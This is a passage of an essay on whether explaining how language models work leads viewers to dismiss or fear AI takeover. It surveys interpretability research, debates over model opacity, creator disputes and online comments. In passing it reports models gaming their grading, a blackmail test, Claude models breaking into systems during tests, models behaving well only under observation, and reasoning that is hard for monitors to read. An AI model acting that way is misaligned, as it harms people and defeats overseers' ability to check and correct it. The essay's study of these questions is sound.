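People who expect an AI takeover mostly base their argument on something other than word prediction. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was a high risk of a takeover within three years. His concern is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. He may be wrong about how far this will go, and three years is a very short time. But his argument concerns the later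 stages of training, which short explainers pass over quickly, so a viewer who dismisses the risk after learning only that a model predicts the next word has not yet heard it.

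## The argument that learning the mechanics shows how little is understood

People who fear AI also appeal to how it works, and they expect viewers to be alarmed by how much nobody can explain. The gaps in understanding are real, but "nobody understands these systems" can mean several things, and people on both sides of the argument shift from one meaning to another.

### Four kinds of understanding

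Knowing a model's architecture means knowing its parts and the arithmetic that connects them. Knowing its training means knowing which text, rules and scores were used to set its parameters. Explaining an output means saying why the model wrote one word rather than another, in terms a person can follow and use to predict its answer to a different question. Guaranteeing behavior means showing that a model will not do a particular thing, even in situations nobody has tried.

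The three-word model in the worked example is small enough for all four. Before the training step, its final matrix gives "mat" the sum of the vector's two numbers, "dog" the second number and "sky" the first. With the vector (1, 2), "mat" scores highest because only its score includes both numbers. The same is true of any vector (a, b) with two positive entries, since a + b is then greater than either a or b. We can therefore know that "mat" is the most likely word for all such vectors without running the program.

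No one can do this for a large model. Anybody with a copy of GPT-3 could print out its final matrix, but the vector that goes into it depends on thousands of other matrices with non-linear functions in between. Nobody could try every input either, because a list of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts. Retracing the arithmetic is possible, but it wouldn't explain why the model produced one token rather than another. It would also take a person about 5,500 years per token, at one multiplication every second without rest, since each token requires roughly one multiplication per parameter.

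| Kind of understanding | A question it would answer | What a mechanical explanation supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | What happens to the text between input and output? | A good answer, in outline |
| Training | How did the parameters get their values? | The method, though short explanations say little about post-training |
| Explaining an output | Why did Claude threaten to expose the engineer's affair? | An answer for toy models only |
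| Guaranteeing behavior | Could it do something like that in real use? | No answer for a large model |

An explainer can show viewers that the gap between the first two rows and the last two exists because training, not a person, sets the numbers. But viewers can't tell from the matrices whether researchers have since worked out what the numbers do. To know that, viewers have to rely on researchers' reports, which change from year to year.

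### Grown, not crafted

The best-known statement of the argument is Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability*, from April 2025, which begins by contrasting language models with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed it to, but when a language model summarizes a financial document, nobody knows at a precise level why it chose those words or why it sometimes gets a fact wrong. Amodei repeats a saying of Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, that these systems are "grown more than they are built". A gardener chooses the species, water, sunlight and trellis, but not the exact shape of the plant.

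Amodei argues that because models are opaque, developers can't reliably predict harmful behavior such as deception, and so they struggle to rule it out. Opacity also makes it hard to find evidence that these dangers are real, because nobody can catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts. That leaves what he calls "vague theoretical arguments", which some people find compelling and others laughable, and he says he can sympathize with both reactions. In a footnote he adds that truly compelling evidence of danger from autonomous AI did not yet exist when he wrote, contrary to what advocates claim.

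This position is more modest than the essay's reputation suggests. It is also partly out of date, because Claude models have since broken into real organizations' systems during tests. But those incidents showed recklessness in pursuit of a task. They did not show a general intent to deceive people and gain power over the world, which is the evidence Amodei said was missing.

Amodei's statement that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" seems too strong. Engineers ran steam engines for more than a century before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics, and surgeons have used general anesthetics since the 1840s without a settled account of how they work. Amodei's footnotes mention economies and snowflakes as things that people understand in principle but not in detail. But a steam engine does one job, and people may never before have built something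 that can do so many things while knowing so little about how it does any of them.

In the chapter "Grown, Not Crafted" of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares share nearly the same premise as Amodei. Engineers understand the process that adjusts a model's numbers, but not how the finished numbers produce speech and behavior. They are somewhat like a biologist who can read a genome but can't say how its owner will think.

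They take the premise much further than Amodei does. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview with Soares, covers the "alien drives" that may emerge from training and the comparison with human evolution. Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, but the people it produced invented contraception. Similarly, on this view, a model that developers reward for approved answers may acquire aims that produce those answers during training but lead to different behavior in situations the training never covered.

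The comparison with evolution is good evidence that this can happen, but it is a single case and doesn't show how often training goes wrong in this way or how bad the results would be. Developers can also examine a model and retrain it, which evolution could not do. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that retraining acts on behavior, and that a model could learn to behave well under observation while its aims stayed the same. Settling this would require examining the aims directly.

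### SciShow and its critic

A much larger audience heard the argument through SciShow, a popular science channel on YouTube. In the 2025 video *We've Lost Control of AI*, the host Hank Green warned of catastrophe and quoted Amodei's essay. *Zebras all the way down*, a critic's draft essay on fromjason.xyz, includes a rough transcription of a few lines in which Green says that computer code can mimic a person's agency "without us really knowing how" and compares a model to a black box that you can't look inside.

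The black box comparison is slightly wrong, because developers can read every parameter and record every intermediate result but don't know how to interpret most of what they see. This matters because a viewer who takes the comparison literally may reasonably object that the code and the mathematics are public knowledge, and may conclude that the whole claim is false.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns about the risk of extinction from AI, paid for the video. The finished essay, fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), objects that this went beyond ordinary sponsorship. Green recommended ControlAI at the end, so "the video itself is the advertisement". The essay also notes that Green dropped the word "extinction" when he read out a one-sentence statement on AI risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a SciShow episode sponsored by ControlAI, presumably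 this one, had 1.8 million views. All the videos on ControlAI's own channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. The group's founder, Andrea Miotti, told the newspaper that there is a "massive awareness gap with the public" and that creators are a big part of how people now get information.

Carl Brown, who has worked in software since the 1980s and runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, replied in *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts*. He extended his criticism to the channels Kurzgesagt and Kyle Hill in *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*. In his written description of the second video, Brown calls the theory of extinction by AI "unsupported nonsense". He also rejects the ideas that nobody can stop or regulate AI development and that AI is as new or different as these channels say. ControlAI had approached him about working together,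 and he disliked what he found when he looked into the group. Fromjason.xyz quotes him as saying that it feels to him like "a propaganda arm of the AI industry".

Some of Brown's corrections are useful. He points out that Anthropic had disabled Claude's safeguards in a weapons-related test that Green described, which viewers ought to know. Testers do this to measure what a model could supply to someone who got around the safeguards, so the result still matters. Brown also complains that SciShow left out another statement, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which mentions disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations. But that statement also warns that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities" and names engineered pandemics among the risks, so its concerns are not limited to present harms.

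Brown says little in his description about whether anyone understands the models. He describes Amodei's essay as "claiming we don't understand how AI works" and links to a separate video of his own as "refuting that essay". He therefore rejects the general claim, but he does not specify which kind of understanding he means, and the dispute depends on that. Amodei agrees that engineers know the architecture and the training, but if Brown means that they can also explain a model's outputs or guarantee its behavior, he disagrees with the researchers whose job is to do so.

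Brown lists 3Blue1Brown's series among his sources. The series is an excellent source on architecture, and its creator, Sanderson, also tells viewers that a model's specific behavior is emergent and very hard to explain.

Brown's suspicion of the sponsor justifies checking what SciShow chose to include, but it is a poor reason to doubt that language models are opaque. fromjason.xyz concedes that ControlAI's funding is hard to trace. More importantly, people with no interest in promoting AI, including Bergstrom, West and Newport, also report this opacity.

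### What researchers can see inside a model

Interpretability researchers have been trying to close the gap in understanding for years, and Amodei summarizes their work up to early 2025. In image models, researchers found single neurons (a neuron is one of the numbers a layer computes) that responded to wheels or to cars, and they could see that the car neuron drew on the wheel neuron. In language models, they found that most neurons responded to an incoherent mixture of words and ideas.

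The researchers attribute this to superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons. For example, two numbers can represent three concepts if each concept is a direction on a plane, 120 degrees from the other two. When one concept is present, it throws off the reading of each of the others by half its own size, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. These errors do little harm if the concepts seldom occur together. The arrangement is efficient, but it makes the model harder to understand by examining one neuron at a time.

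To untangle the mixture, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Many of these items, which they call features, make sense to people. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for music that expresses discontent. When its researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. They could also trace some chains of features, such as when a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and activity for "Dallas" triggered "Texas", which together with "capital" led to "Austin".

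The rhyme-planning result came from the same line of work, and it does explain an output. But Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be about 3 percent of them. He still said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and he set Anthropic the goal of being able to detect most model problems by 2027.

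Expectations have since come down. Neel Nanda, who runs the corresponding team at Google DeepMind, once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. In an interview that Wiblin summarizes, he describes moving from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Sparse autoencoders, the field's biggest bet, had fallen short of expectations. For some purposes they did worse than probes, simple classifiers that researchers train to recognize one chosen thing in a model's internal activity. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Lewis Smith and their colleagues announced that the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems.

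Anthropic's team made a similar announcement a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to aim for a full account of a model's mechanisms, breaking it into components and describing how they interact. That has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Tools that turn internal activity into readable text have worked better, and Anthropic uses them in the monitors it runs on its working models. Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

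Lindsey explains the shift partly by saying that judging models by what they write is becoming less safe. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that investigators of the recent break-ins needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and its transcript may not show this.

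A tool called the Jacobian lens gives some idea of how the newer methods work. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. In the three-word model, the table for the last step is the final matrix. Raising the vector's second number by 0.1 raises the scores of "mat" and "dog" by 0.1 and leaves the score of "sky" unchanged. In a large model, the table for an intermediate layer differs from one text to the next, so researchers average it over many positions in many texts. They use the average to read out the concepts that the layer represents. In the Dallas example, they would hope to see "Texas" before the model writes "Austin".

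Averaging lets in noise from unhelpful positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort the activity at each layer into clusters, fit a separate table to each, and mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, this method showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. They ask readers to treat the work like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and the method gives only a partial reading even when it works.

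Researchers can partly explain some of a model's outputs, with effort, and can sometimes find a fault, so it is false that nobody can explain anything a model does. In one exercise that Amodei describes, a team deliberately introduced a flaw into a model and several other teams worked out what was wrong, some of them using interpretability tools. Nanda, quoted in *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate that a model is misaligned, but says that "failure to do so tells us little". He doesn't think any current line of research will produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence.

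### Relying on things nobody fully understands

One possible answer is that people can responsibly use and regulate a system without fully understanding its internals. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, made this case in a VentureBeat interview about Amodei's essay, calling the opposite belief a "fallacy of inscrutability". People usually judge a technology by whether it performs reliably in real conditions. Kapoor thinks interpretability is valuable but "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behavior. Developers can, for example, filter a model's answers without knowing how it produced them.

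In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll argued that people can always understand software at a higher level, through its design and the purpose it is used for. When an organization's software looks like a black box, that is often because the organization prefers it that way. This is a good argument about a program that scores loan applicants, because its purpose is narrow and the bank can be held accountable for it. The argument is weaker for a general-purpose model, because an inspector would learn very little about what to check from a purpose like "answer whatever people ask".

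Physicists have also used Monte Carlo simulations that were inscrutable in practice. These simulations estimate a system's likely behavior by repeatedly drawing random numbers. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, recalls that the philosopher Paul Humphreys compared neural networks with them. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, discusses a related complaint that people who demand transparency from AI apply a double standard, since human experts can't fully reveal their reasoning either.

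Both comparisons show that opacity alone is no reason to refuse to use something, and that people rely on other evidence when they lack understanding. Physicists can compare a simulation with experiments and with simpler cases they have solved exactly. We trust a surgeon because of their training, their record of past operations and our long experience of how people make mistakes. In both cases, good past performance is evidence of how the next use or operation will go, because conditions are similar and the simulation or surgeon isn't adapting to the test.

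That last condition is in doubt for language models. Amodei compares questioning a model about deception to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. The answer may be informative, but it isn't reliable. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Kapoor's standard of reliable performance under real conditions is sensible, but it is hard to know when a model has met it, particularly for events so rare and harmful that nobody can wait for a track record.

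This objection doesn't undermine another of Kapoor's points, that a model's capability is different from its power, which depends on the tools and systems people connect it to. An opaque model that can only write text to a careful reader has little power, however capable it is. Regulators could therefore limit a model's power before scientists understand how it works, and Newport's proposal to restrict agent loops would do that. But companies are connecting models to more and more tools and systems.

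The two camps are closer on interpretability than they were in 2025. By the end of 2026, the teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind both treated it as one useful tool among several, which is roughly what Kapoor had said. The AI companies also share his broader premise when it suits them. According to a June 2025 *Behind the Curtain* column in Axios, none of them disputes that it can't fully explain its models, but they argue that people don't need to fully understand a technology to tame or trust it. They may turn out to be right, but each has a strong commercial interest in believing this.

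### From "not understood" to "dangerous"

A system can be poorly understood and still be harmless. Nobody chose the values of the 4,192 parameters in Karpathy's *microgpt*, the program that invents first names, and few people would care to work out what each one does, but the program is harmless because it can only print names. A nuclear bomb is dangerous even though physicists understand it very well. How dangerous a system is depends on what it can do, what it has access to and how it tends to behave. Opacity makes it hard to know how a system tends to behave, but it is not evidence of what the system can do or what it has access to.

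Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous tendency, and testers look for it and find nothing. If the tests would catch it 95 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm, the chance falls to (0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9), or about 0.6 percent. If they would catch it only half the time, the chance falls to 5.3 percent. If the model can recognize a test and behave well during it, the chance may stay close to 10 percent. Better interpretability would make a clean result stronger evidence of safety, and without it, good behavior in tests is less reassuring than it looks.

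However, the models' opacity doesn't justify starting at 10 percent rather than 1 percent. A person who starts at 1 percent and sees the same mediocre tests ends at about 0.5 percent. When the evidence is this weak, people stay near their starting estimates, and Amodei suspected that something like this had made the debate so polarized.

Newport can therefore accept that language models are poorly understood and dismiss the risk of a takeover without contradicting himself. He thinks nobody is close to building a system capable of one, and a system can be both poorly understood and weak.

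The opacity is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, because if no one knows what training will produce, no one knows that it will produce something lethal. They argue that few of the aims a powerful system might have are compatible with human survival, so a process nobody can steer will almost certainly produce aims that aren't. A critic can reply that developers influence the result by repeatedly discarding models that behave badly. The two sides mainly disagree about whether this selects for good aims or only for good behavior under observation, and the tools for looking inside a model can't yet settle that.

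## What viewers write in the comments

Both conclusions appear throughout online discussions of AI, often in the same thread. Some commenters write that a language model is just statistics, and others reply that nobody can explain what the numbers do. Comments that draw either conclusion from an explanation of how models work that the commenter has just watched are much harder to find. The best-documented discussions took place on forums or under written essays, not under the videos themselves, and most of the discussions about videos concern AI risk rather than how models work.

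### After a video about transformers

The closest thing to a comment section for a video on how language models work is an April 2024 thread on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Commenters were discussing a video that explained transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It was probably one of Sanderson's, since his video on attention came out that month and Willison (2024), in *3Blue1Brown*, called it by far the clearest explanation of the topic he had seen.

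Much of the thread is unrelated to danger. Xcelerate, who has a background in quantum chemistry, noticed parallels between the model's calculations and quantum mechanics, and others replied by discussing light cones and whether time is continuous.

One commenter wrote that "there is no good explanation why it works". Another replied that the explanation was simple, saying that the model fits probabilities to text and that "mat" follows "the cat sat on the" because it is the most frequent next word in the data. This commenter saw no mystery in that and thought nobody with formal training in applied statistics would be fooled.

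Others disagreed. One commenter asked a model how many "kjsdhlisrnj", a nonsense word, a person has after adding one to one. The model answered two, although the word had almost certainly never appeared in its training text. The skeptic called this trivial because a number is likely to follow "how many" and "two" is likely to follow one and another one. The same commenter mentioned OthelloGPT, a model that learned from lists of moves in the board game Othello and built an internal representation of a board it had never seen. The skeptic replied that enough moves can reveal a game's rules, but no amount of text fully describes the world.

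The skeptic most firmly denied that a model has a mind. In the skeptic's view, a model that says "I like what you're wearing" never says it because it likes what you are wearing. But the same person wrote that "we should be very concerned" about people conditioning themselves with language models, as if in the boxes where the psychologist B. F. Skinner trained animals with rewards. So someone can hold a very strong version of the "just autocomplete" view and still worry about harm, though this harm is far from catastrophe. The video also probably didn't create the skeptic's opinion. The skeptic described an effort to inform people against a whole "media ecosystem", which sounds like a view formed well before April 2024.

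### Threads about videos on AI risk

Carl Brown's reply to SciShow started an argument on Lemmy, a network of discussion forums. In one of the most popular comments, with 74 upvotes, a user argued that even the most advanced language model possible could never become artificial general intelligence (AI as broadly capable as a person). The commenter compared expecting this to expecting a car to reach space if its wheels spun fast enough. Like Newport, the commenter based a claim about what the machine can do on the type of machine it is, but the commenter drew no conclusion about danger.

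Another commenter listed "We have no idea how it works" among the things that are simply true about AI. That comment got 10 upvotes, and a reply calling AI "just software" got 23. The reply compared a model to the weather, which is hard to predict although people know how it works. The first commenter then narrowed the claim, saying that people understand each part, which is basic math, but can't trace how a trillion parts together turn a request for a penguin into a picture of a penguin and not a bear. The response was "Okay, but who cares?", with the argument that nobody needs to track every air molecule in a room to understand its temperature and pressure.

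By this point the two commenters agreed on the facts and disagreed only about whether they matter. The comparison with air is weaker than it looks, because physicists have a theory that explains air pressure in terms of molecules, but nobody has a comparable theory that explains a language model's behavior in terms of its parameters. The commenter who stressed the lack of understanding called the future of AI "frightening", but the reason given was the amount of low-quality AI content, or "slop", already around, not loss of control.

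Lemmy users had mixed reactions to the video. A comment with 30 upvotes objected that Brown had shown only that he disapproved of comparing AI with the Manhattan Project, not that the comparison was inaccurate. Discussion of his second video was more one-sided and did not mention how models work. corbin recommended it to a forum as "fully in line with what we normally post here", then discussed who was paying the creators he criticized.

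The clearest dismissal of the risk of losing control of AI was a comment in a thread about a different video, which suggested that warnings of extinction might be a lie with ulterior motives. The commenter wrote that generative models are "far from intelligent" and that the concerns are energy use and human misuse, "not that they're going to go rogue". The video had already offered viewers that conclusion, so the comment isn't evidence of what explaining how models work would do.

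*Superintelligence?*, a critique on the University of Texas computer science website, responds at greater length to a video about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies build superintelligence within a few years. The writer thinks the video is important but "wildly speculative". Before criticizing it, the writer explains that a language model predicts the next best word, then argues that superintelligence will have to wait until someone solves the problems of context and computing power. This viewer used an explanation of how language models work to respond to a video about risk, whereas the worry about explainers is that viewers watch the explanation first and then dismiss the risk.

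### Readers of essays and newspapers

The replies to Scott Alexander's essay on next-token prediction come from readers, not viewers, and the essay argues against the "just autocomplete" view. One reader suggested that people who say AI is "just maths" consider themselves materialists but have never really applied the idea to their own minds. Another thought that much of the public already dislikes AI, and that this leads people to deny that anything interesting happens when a model answers. If the second reader is right, the autocomplete argument would be common in comment sections even if no explainer had persuaded anyone of it.

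One reply, unusually, describes a change of mind. Its writer said the essay was the first to suggest to them that the resemblance between AI and human thought might be more than superficial, though they were "still not totally convinced". Thousands of comments like this under explainer videos would be useful to researchers, but this one doesn't mention danger.

A larger set of comments comes from The New York Times, which published a guest essay by Nate Soares after the Hugging Face break-in. LessWrong forum user gabrielrecc had the AI model Claude Fable sort 199 reader comments with at least two upvotes into 29 themes, assigning each comment to only one. Seven of the themes are relevant to this dispute or show how the votes were spread.

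| Theme | Comments | Upvotes | Upvotes per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greed will keep the race going | 8 | 547 | 68 |
| Slow AI down and regulate it | 12 | 456 | 38 |
| Loss of control may be near | 11 | 246 | 22 |
| AI is not an "agent" and wants nothing | 16 | 200 | 13 |
| The alarm is itself marketing | 8 | 152 | 19 |
| Whether it really thinks is beside the point | 4 | 100 | 25 |
| The threat is overblown | 4 | 13 | 3 |

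The most common theme in readers' comments was that AI is not an agent. It made up 8 percent of comments but ranked only ninth in upvotes, with less than 5 percent of them. gabrielrecc concludes that existential risk is well within the range of acceptable opinion, at least among the newspaper's left-leaning readers.

Someone replied that the "not an agent" and "marketing" views seemed to be the most common everywhere else: under YouTube videos, on Reddit, on Hacker News and among colleagues. In the newspaper's comments section, the two together made up 12 percent of comments and 8 percent of upvotes. Both observations could be accurate, since these places attract different people, and the person who replied said some hidden filtering might be involved. The counts are also rough because a model sorted the comments, and one saying that AI wants nothing and that companies profit from pretending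 otherwise could have gone under either theme.

### How creators respond

Some creators make videos in response to comments. After *No, AI Will Not Doom Us All*, Brown made another video to address a study that commenters had raised and that he considered bad. In the description of *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, he lists five videos that he criticizes, including *Responding to (mostly) Thoughtful AI Comments*. Evidently a creator on the other side of the argument also devoted a whole video to comments. Brown gives only the title, which doesn't show whether any of the comments were about autocomplete.

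In the podcast episode on superintelligence, Newport reads out comments on an earlier episode about slowing progress. He chose ones that he thought added something, and none of them disagreed with him. One commenter wrote that diminishing returns had been obvious for a while, another that companies were using AI as a scapegoat for ordinary layoffs, and a third that people like OpenAI's Sam Altman are "brilliant con artists".

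In the same episode, a listener whose brother-in-law had sent them an article about the blackmail test asked, "How can I not be scared of this technology?" Newport answered with his account of word guessers and control programs. He used a mechanical explanation as reassurance, which is what the worriers fear, but he did so deliberately and the listener had asked to be reassured. Nobody recorded whether the listener felt better afterwards.

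### Studies of AI videos

Researchers have studied what AI videos contain and how far they spread. *Rage against the machine?* (Schwarz and Unselt, 2024) compares how YouTube videos present threats from AI and what society could do about them. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (Omeonga wa Kayembe, 2025) looks for recurring themes in popular videos. *YouTube Content Creators and AI Imaginaries* (Padilla, 2026) examines how Spanish-language creators answer the question "What is artificial intelligence?" *Memes > Doom* (2026) surveys both YouTube and TikTok.

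| Study | Sample | What the researchers examined |
|---|---|---|
| Schwarz and Unselt | YouTube videos from 2018 | Presentation of threats and remedies, plus views and engagement |
| Omeonga wa Kayembe | 157 English-language videos | Titles and descriptions, plus counts of views, likes and comments |
| Padilla | 31 Spanish-language videos | Captions |
| *Memes > Doom* | About 25,000 videos from 2026 | Transcripts, weighted by views |

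None of the four sources is a study of what commenters wrote. They still help us judge how often the public encounters either argument, and explanations of how language models work seem to be a small part of what people watch about AI.

Padilla started with 60,603 videos from 2023 and 2024 and kept the 514 in Spanish whose titles asked what AI is. Of these, 31 had more than 10,000 views. Technical explanation was scarce. Most creators compared AI to human intelligence, and only one, on a mathematics channel, defined it as a branch of mathematics. Claims that not even the engineers understand AI were common, and six of the 31 videos raised the possibility of a machine uprising. The videos told viewers that nobody understands AI without first explaining what people do understand, so viewers' reactions could not test whether learning the mechanics is what alarms people.

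Omeonga wa Kayembe's study covered videos about AI's effect on people's lives and excluded purely technical tutorials, which are the videos relevant to this question. Of the 157 videos, 23 fell under "ethical and existential risks", a theme that included both hostile machines and ordinary ethical dilemmas, and 43 fell under advances and innovations. The words associated with high views and many comments were often about entertainment, such as "lego" and "animation". Titles and descriptions show what creators expected people to click on, but the study treats the themes it found in them as evidence of what society thinks about AI.

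*Memes > Doom* transcribed the videos and used language models to classify them, then checked the classifications against samples that people had audited. Videos that embraced AI outnumbered those that resisted it by about three to one. Existential risk made up 8 percent of the resisting content, behind creative theft at 22 percent, deepfakes and misinformation at 19, and job losses at 13. If the three-to-one ratio also holds for views, existential risk accounts for about 2 percent of the whole. The most popular videos about existential risk were often clips of well-known figures, such as Geoffrey Hinton, giving their opinions. The study found videos by searching for words that suggest approval or disapproval of AI, so it would tend to miss a neutral lesson on matrix multiplication.

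A reader of *Memes > Doom* objected that it classified the creators' feelings rather than the audience's. A video with two million views and a comment section full of complaints about slop would count the same as one that viewers loved. This is a fair objection to treating the result as public opinion, though using comments would also have problems.

Schwarz and Unselt studied YouTube videos from 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Most either balanced threats with remedies or presented no threat at all, and the researchers thought these videos did not deal adequately with the risks or explain how society should respond. Public alarm about AI that year is very unlikely to have come mainly from YouTube, but the finding is too old to describe what viewers see now.

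### Why comments cannot settle the question

If an explainer video had 1,000,000 views and 3,000 comments, and 300 of those comments said that AI is "just autocomplete", those 300 would equal 10 percent of the comments and 0.03 percent of the views. Anyone scrolling through the comments would see the opinion often, but nobody would know what the people behind the other 997,000 views thought, because they left no comment.

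The 300 comments could come from very different audiences. Suppose each view is a different person and nobody comments twice. If 1 percent of the viewers who think "just autocomplete" say so in a comment, then 30,000 viewers think it, or 3 percent of the audience. If only 0.1 percent of them comment, then 300,000 think it, or 30 percent. In the first case, people with this opinion are about 3.6 times as likely to comment as everyone else, and in the second they are about a quarter as likely. Either is plausible. Viewers with this opinion may be eager to correct a video they think overhypes AI, or they may find the subject boring and leave without commenting.

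Real comment sections are also much smaller than the audiences they seem to represent. *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts* drew 41 comments on Lemmy, or one for about every 44,000 views of the SciShow episode, based on the figure in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Even that ratio may overstate how many viewers commented, because the commenters were discussing Brown's reply and some may never have watched the episode. One person answering gabrielrecc recalled a statistic that about 1 percent of users write 90 percent of comments. The exact figure may be wrong, but most viewers clearly don't write anything.

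People choose whether to watch an explainer, and only some of those who watch it comment. When gchadwick praised Karpathy's teaching on Hacker News, another user replied that colleagues who were "extremely invested" in what language models can do had shown no interest in his explanations. If such people rarely watch explainers, the comments will underrepresent them, regardless of how the explanations would have affected them.

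Ranking then determines which comments other viewers see. YouTube shows "top comments" first by default, so a researcher who copies the first hundred gets the ones the platform ranks highest. This can matter a lot, since the most common theme in the New York Times comments was far from the most upvoted. Moderators also remove some comments, and not every comment comes from a person. Alexander banned one commenter for a month after he judged the comment to be AI-written and a detection program classified it the same way.

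Even a perfect survey of every viewer after the video would not show what they believed before it. If 30 percent of the audience in the invented case think "just autocomplete" at the end, the comments would look the same whether the video had spread the idea, raising the share from 20 percent, or had led some viewers to drop it, lowering the share from 40 percent.

### A better way to count

Comments can still show which arguments people make and which ideas they conflate, provided that researchers don't treat all comments containing the word "autocomplete" as one category. Researchers could ask three separate questions about each comment and record whether the writer answers yes, answers no or doesn't address each one. The sample comments here are invented.

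| Question | A comment that says no | A comment that says yes |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: can AI do difficult things that matter, or will it? | "It can't even count the letters in a word." | "It found a bug my whole team had missed." |
| Mind: does it understand, intend or want anything? | "There's nobody in there." | "It knew it was lying." |
| Danger: could it cause a large-scale catastrophe? | "No chatbot is ever going to wipe anyone out." | "This could get millions of people killed." |

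The coder would also note the reason each commenter gives, such as how the model works, companies' motives or personal experience. A comment would count as dismissal only if it denies the danger because of how the model works, so one that denies it because the commenter thinks the warnings are marketing would not count.

A coder would mark the Hacker News skeptic "no" on mind and leave danger blank, because worrying about users who condition themselves is not a view about catastrophe. The Lemmy user who wrote about the car that can't reach space would get a "no" on ability alone. The person who wrote that generative models are not going to go rogue comes closest to dismissal, giving "far from intelligent" as the reason. That person also worries about misuse, so the coder would need to separate loss of control from other kinds of catastrophe. The New York Times readers who thought it irrelevant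 whether AI really thinks would get a "yes" on danger only if they had a large-scale disaster in mind.

A careful coder could not answer any of the three questions from a comment that says only "lol, autocomplete", because the writer might mean that AI is stupid, mindless or harmless. In the invented video, the coder might find that only 30 of the 300 autocomplete comments deny the danger. That would be 1 percent of all comments, rather than the 10 percent that mention autocomplete.

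The researchers should draw comments at random from the whole comment section, count each account once, and keep each reply with the comment it answers, since many replies make no sense alone. They should also mark the few comments in which people say what they used to think. These are the only comments that bear directly on whether opinions changed, though people remember their earlier opinions imperfectly.

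Two people should code the same comments independently and correct their rate of agreement for chance. Suppose they read the 300 autocomplete comments for denial of danger. Both mark the same 20, both leave the same 250 unmarked, and each marks 15 that the other does not. They agree on 270 of 300, or 90 percent, but two people who each marked 35 comments at random would agree on about 79 percent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible. Here it is (0.90 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79), or about 0.51 before rounding the inputs, which is only moderate agreement. The most likely cause is that one coder is guessing what "just autocomplete" implies about danger, and the remedy is a firmer rule to code only what the commenter wrote.

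## How an explanation could change a viewer's sense of danger

Comments show which conclusions people reach, but not how a video could have led them there. Psychologists have studied several processes that might do so, mostly with topics unrelated to AI, such as nuclear power, zippers and criminal trials. Some would lower perceived risk and others would raise it. Several of the original findings are well supported, but the experiments did not test whether they apply to language models.

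### Making AI less unfamiliar

In the 1970s, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and their colleagues studied why people fear some technologies more than far deadlier ones. They asked members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, on nine scales. The answers fell along two dimensions. Dread risk covers harms that are catastrophic, fatal and frightening on a gut level. Unknown risk covers harms that are new, delayed and involuntary, and that neither scientists nor the people exposed fully understand. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) presents such research as a way to anticipate how the public will respond to a hazard.

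An explainer video could lower perceived risk by making AI seem more familiar. Showing how a model turns text into tokens, vectors and probabilities makes the process less mysterious, and comparing it to phone autocomplete makes it seem less new.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the original 1978 study online. They recruited 83 US residents in August 2013 and excluded eight who had clearly not read the instructions. People ranked the 30 risks in almost the same order as in 1978, and the same two dimensions explained the ranking. But dread mattered more than in 1978, and it depended more on whether people take on the risk voluntarily and can control it.

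This weakens the prediction for AI, because understanding matrix multiplication gives viewers no control over what companies build and no way to opt out of a disaster. A video might make AI much less unknown but leave most of the dread in place. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) reports that lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third dimension for half of the risks it examined. If the same is true of AI, researchers would need to ask viewers about control separately.

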